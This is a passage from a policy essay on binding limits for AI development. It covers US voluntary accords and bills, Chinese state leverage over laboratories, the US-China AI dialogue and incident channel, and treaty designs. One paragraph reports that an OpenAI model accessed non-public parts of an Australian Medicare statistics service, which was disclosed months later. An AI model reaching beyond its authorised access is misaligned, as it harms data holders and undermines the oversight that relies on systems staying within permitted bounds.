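The US government has so far relied mostly on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, not just systems that surpass people. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

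On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed either deadline would break its promise but not the law. If a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception.

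Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
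- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would give a president the legal power to promise Beijing a slower pace. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

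California already has a binding law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not limit what they may train.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it limit the pace of AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements | No | Only for as long as each company chooses |
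| White House Accord | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Not law | Not directly, though a regulator could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft only | Yes, if the government used the power |
| Federal chip export rules | Yes | Only for foreign developers |

The US government can still put heavy pressure on a single company, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such pressure is a poor basis for a treaty, because China would want assurance that any limit applied to every American developer and would outlast a president's dispute with one company.

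### What binds Chinese laboratories

Beijing has shown it can stop a large technology company at short notice. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, that would have raised at least $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. State-backed funds have since taken small stakes in units of Alibaba and ByteDance, which give the government a say in how those units are run.

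The Chinese government also tells AI developers which chips to use. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told leading companies to stop buying a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A year later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that few Chinese orders had arrived for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, because the country was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

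However, a company cannot carry out an order to use a chip that is inadequate for the work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures.

None of this shows that Beijing controls how fast its laboratories advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules exempt research that a company keeps internal, so they give officials power over releases but not over training runs. Like American companies, Chinese ones have also made voluntary safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set drafted by a government-backed industry alliance.

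Xi Jinping doesn't need the consent of a body like the Senate, so he could probably impose a pause on his own companies more easily than an American president could. But dozens of capable developers work in China, often with support from competing city and provincial governments, and officials would first have to find out who was training what. Outsiders would also find it harder to discover a breach in China. If an American developer broke a limit, Beijing might learn of it through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a newspaper investigation. Washington could rely much less on such sources in China, so it would want stronger inspections in return.

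### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments have promised before to talk about AI. Joe Biden and Xi agreed on official talks in November 2023, although a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

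Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). The summit also created a Board of Trade for less sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says this seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room", and calls the new boards a management device rather than a strategic settlement.

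By July the US and Chinese governments had released few details of their AI dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who valued the talks because they would show Washington where China was going. She also wanted to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials suspect that motive, they have good reason to say little.

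The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This made AI part of the trade negotiations, with Bessent and China's commerce ministry closely involved. Trade officials can offer concessions on tariffs and chips in exchange for safety measures. But they do not command either country's armed forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

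Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Americans said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese version calls it the AI Dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

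On 10 November Bessent said he expected officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account does not mention the pledge. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human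 control. Xinhua also reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

The November round produced an oral understanding that only one side has described. The Chinese account mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over chips is unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

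The military pledge still has one advantage over a limit on training, because governments command their own armed forces and neither leader needs a company's consent to keep it. The pledge is vague because, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is "involved", and neither country could tell from outside whether the other's officers were doing more than that. Both may keep the pledge anyway as long as they distrust their own machines. It will be harder to keep if one side believes that waiting for a person would lose a battle.

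### The incident channel and the hot line

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The short hot line agreement of June 1963 required each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. An annex set out the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the number of teleprinters each side would supply.

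Nobody has said what counts as an incident for the AI channel, as its critics point out. The 1963 hot line agreement did not define one either. It said only that the line was for "time of emergency" and did not oblige either side to send anything. The duty to report came with an agreement signed in September 1971, which required each superpower to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless.

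| | Hot line, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Signed agreement with a technical annex | Signed agreement | A sentence in each government's summary |
| When to use it | "Time of emergency" | Nuclear accidents and unexplained warnings | "Incidents", undefined |
| Duty to report | None | Immediate | None published, though Bessent expects prompt warnings |
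| Who receives the message | Head of government | The other government | Not announced |
| Duty to contain the danger | None | Yes | None published |

The AI channel is meant to do what the 1971 agreement did, but so far it is less detailed than the 1963 agreement. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

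Nuclear weapons belonged to the armed forces, so an accident reached the government through its own chain of command, whereas an AI incident would usually begin inside a company. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Chinese officials might have spent the summer treating it as American espionage, and the US government could not have corrected them if it had not known what happened.

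California's law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A hotline that reaches Beijing in minutes would save little time if a developer had taken two weeks to report the incident. Each government needs to require quick warnings from its own developers before it can promise them to the other. This would be a modest first use of the two-level game, since companies would have to report incidents rather than give up a lead. In September, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats.

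### States outside the pair

Most governments are not part of these talks, but some proposals for wider agreements would include them. The most forceful is *multi-sovereign deterrence*, which extends MAIM to many states. A new international organisation would move most of the world's frontier chips into a few secure sites and could cut off any project that broke the rules. Every member state could also monitor the sites and halt dangerous work, first through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. France, Britain and the European Union could start the coalition before the United States or China joined, and announce in advance what they would act against.

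An off-switch is a much safer threat than a missile, because a mistaken shutdown can be reversed. It also prevents the organisation, or any one member, from taking control of AI for itself. But if every member has a switch, one member's panic is enough to stop the project. Suppose each of seven members has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 40 per cent chance of missing a real danger. If any one of them can stop the project, there is a 30 per cent chance of a needless halt. If three have to agree, that chance falls to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of missing a real danger is about 10 per cent.

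The greater difficulty is reaching such an agreement. The United States and China have received about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, and they would have to hand most of their best chips to an organisation that others could shut down. European governments cannot force them to. A French threat to disable an American data centre would not be believable, because France depends heavily on the United States for its security and chips. European governments would have more influence through what they supply. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, although Washington also has influence over its exports.

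A 2025 proposal from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, restricts dangerous research and tracks chips to check that members comply. Other countries would join on the same terms. Starting with the two strongest states avoids having to coerce them, but it depends on their wanting the limits, and MIRI accepts that the political will does not yet exist.

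### Starting with two or with many

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent for a deal between two states that others later joined. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. Almost every country has since joined.

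India did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because the treaty let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. Similar unfairness is the best objection to starting an AI agreement with only the United States and China. The two might freeze their lead and ask the rest of the world to accept it, and some of the excluded countries could undermine the deal. Developers might move to a country outside the agreement. Taiwan makes the chips, but Beijing does not recognise its government and would be unlikely to accept it as a party, so Washington would have to cover Taiwanese factories through US export rules.

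A broad treaty from the start would be fairer and better suited to the danger of an engineered pathogen, which can come from anywhere. The best objection is that too many countries would have a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and three decades later it is still not in force. Even if each of the 44 had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 10 per cent.

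American policy is a more immediate obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi favours shared international rules and called for them in Shanghai in July. For now, the only forum both governments accept is their bilateral one.

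That favours starting with two parties, especially for a pause, which needs every developer near the frontier but few others. The objection about fairness is easier to meet later than the objection about vetoes, provided the first two parties publish their terms and let others join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, successfully expanded this way. It took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. Its limits on trade with outsiders gave them a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

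A treaty on AI could use shares of compute in the same way, but the United States, with 72 per cent, could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. At 80 per cent, it would need either China or other countries holding just under half of the chips outside the two. A threshold above 90 per cent would make China indispensable, but it would also let other countries with a tenth of the world's compute block the treaty. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as required members and give no other country a veto.
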